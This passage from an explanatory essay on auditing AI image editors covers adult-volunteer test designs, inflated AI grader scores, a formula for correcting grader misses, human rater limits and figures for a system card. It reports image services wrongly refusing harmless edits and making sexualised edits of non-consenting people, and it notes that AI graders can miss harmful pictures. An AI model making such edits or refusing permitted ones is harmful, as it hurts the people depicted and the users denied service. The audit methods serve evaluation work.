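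An outside auditor can still learn something about how a service treats children. Adult volunteers could supply dated photos of themselves at 15, 17, 19 and 22, and the auditor could request only harmless edits. This would measure how often the service wrongly refuses at the ages where software makes most of its mistakes. The auditor could also test rules that protect children from non-sexual harms, such as OpenAI's ban on shaming minors for their appearance, which could show whether the service detected that the person was young.

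Consenting adults can take part in tests of sexualised edits, as the Reuters reporters did with Grok, but the pictures could leak and the company may keep copies. The auditor should use the mildest request that tests the behaviour. If a service edits a volunteer's photo to show her in lingerie after the user has said that the volunteer doesn't consent, it has failed, and the auditor doesn't need to request anything more explicit.

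Thousands of forbidden requests from one account will look like the abuse that companies try to detect, so companies may suspend an auditor's account. They could prevent this by registering auditors' accounts, but they could then treat those accounts differently. A sensible compromise is to use registered accounts for most of the audit and send a small sample of harmless requests from ordinary ones.

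### Correcting the graders

A small team can't look carefully at tens of thousands of pictures, so auditors use AI models as graders. These models can give scores that are too high. Seo and colleagues had people and AI models score, from 1 to 5, how well three image editors had followed their instructions.

| Editor | AI graders | People |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 4.63 | 3.86 |
| Step1X-Edit | 3.90 | 2.97 |
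| Qwen-Image-Edit | 4.60 | 4.12 |

An audit that relied on the AI scores would probably miss many cases where an editor returned a picture but ignored much of the request.

High agreement with people on the ranking of pictures doesn't rule this out. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.962 between the average scores of three AI graders and three people, but a grader that rated every picture one point too safe would still correlate perfectly with people. Their graders also included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano, which are related to two of the systems they tested. If a model fails to detect that a picture is harmful when making it, a related model may also fail to detect this when grading it.

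To correct the totals, people have to check a sample of what the grader passed as well as what it flagged. Suppose a service returns 10,000 pictures and the grader flags 200, of which people confirm 120. They also examine a random 500 of the other 9,800 and find two violations. The estimated total is

120 + 9,800 · (2 / 500) ≈ 159.

The raw count of 200 would have been too high, and the confirmed count of 120 too low. The estimate is still rough, because two violations in 500 unflagged pictures are consistent with a total anywhere from about 125 to 260. Examining more unflagged pictures would narrow that range.

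Human graders make mistakes too. When Fontana and colleagues compared their judgements of Grok's images, they disagreed about whether some pictures showed a real person, whether the original and the edit showed the same person, and whether some images were intimate. Raters in Seo and colleagues' study had an estimated 25 to 30 minutes to judge 100 pairs of portraits, or 15 to 18 seconds to compare each pair and answer five questions. Of the 30 raters, 17 were White, eight were Black and only one was Asian, although about 43% of the portraits showed East Asian, Southeast Asian or Indian people. People often find faces from less familiar groups harder to tell apart, so an auditor should recruit raters from the groups in the photos. Raters shouldn't know what the AI grader decided.

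More raters make the verdicts more reliable but expose more people to disturbing pictures. To limit this exposure, Fontana and colleagues had only one person review the flagged cases. An auditor could use three raters for ordinary portraits and one for sexual or violent material, with a second rater checking a small sample of that material.

### What only the company can report

Only the company that runs an image generator can take a random sample of real edits, have trained staff review it under strict privacy rules, and report violations per million edits. It should publish counts as well as percentages, since X Corp.'s claim that violations on Grok had fallen by about half meant little without the original number.

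The company also knows how many refused users appeal and how often it reverses its decision. If 1,000 of 100,000 refused users appeal and 400 win, the 40% reversal rate probably overstates the share of all refusals that were wrong, since users with a good case are more likely to appeal. Reviewing a random sample of refusals would give a better estimate. The appeals would still help the company find edits that its filters misjudge.

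Error rates for different groups are harder to measure from real traffic. To compare them directly, a company would have to label the apparent ethnicity of everyone in its users' photos, which would be invasive and legally risky. It could instead run its current filters on photos of people who have consented to this use, and publish the results. Unlike an outsider, it could report each filter's errors separately and show how they change with the threshold.

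Complaints from the people depicted are the most direct evidence about consent, which graders cannot determine from the image alone. The number of complaints will greatly understate the problem, because many people never learn that the picture exists, but it is still worth publishing, along with how long the company took to act.

A useful system card would include these figures:

- the number of uploaded photos of people, and the share of requests refused at each stage
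- violations and over-refusals for edits of real people, separated into sexual, humiliating and deceptive edits
- the number of prompts and people behind each test result, with a margin of error
- how often the age filter misses minors and wrongly flags adults, for each year of age from 14 to 25
- refusals, violations and identity changes by sex, age and skin tone
- how often human reviewers disagreed with the automated grader, including on pictures it had passed
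- confirmed violations per million real edits, from a random sample
- appeals received, decisions reversed and the typical waiting time
- complaints from people depicted, the share upheld and the time to removal
- results for the previous model on the same tests

A company may worry that publishing some of these numbers would help people get around its filters. It could reasonably withhold the prompts, and perhaps the results for very narrow categories, and show them to auditors in confidence. But this worry does little to justify withholding the number of appeals or the share of adults whom the age filter mistakes for children.
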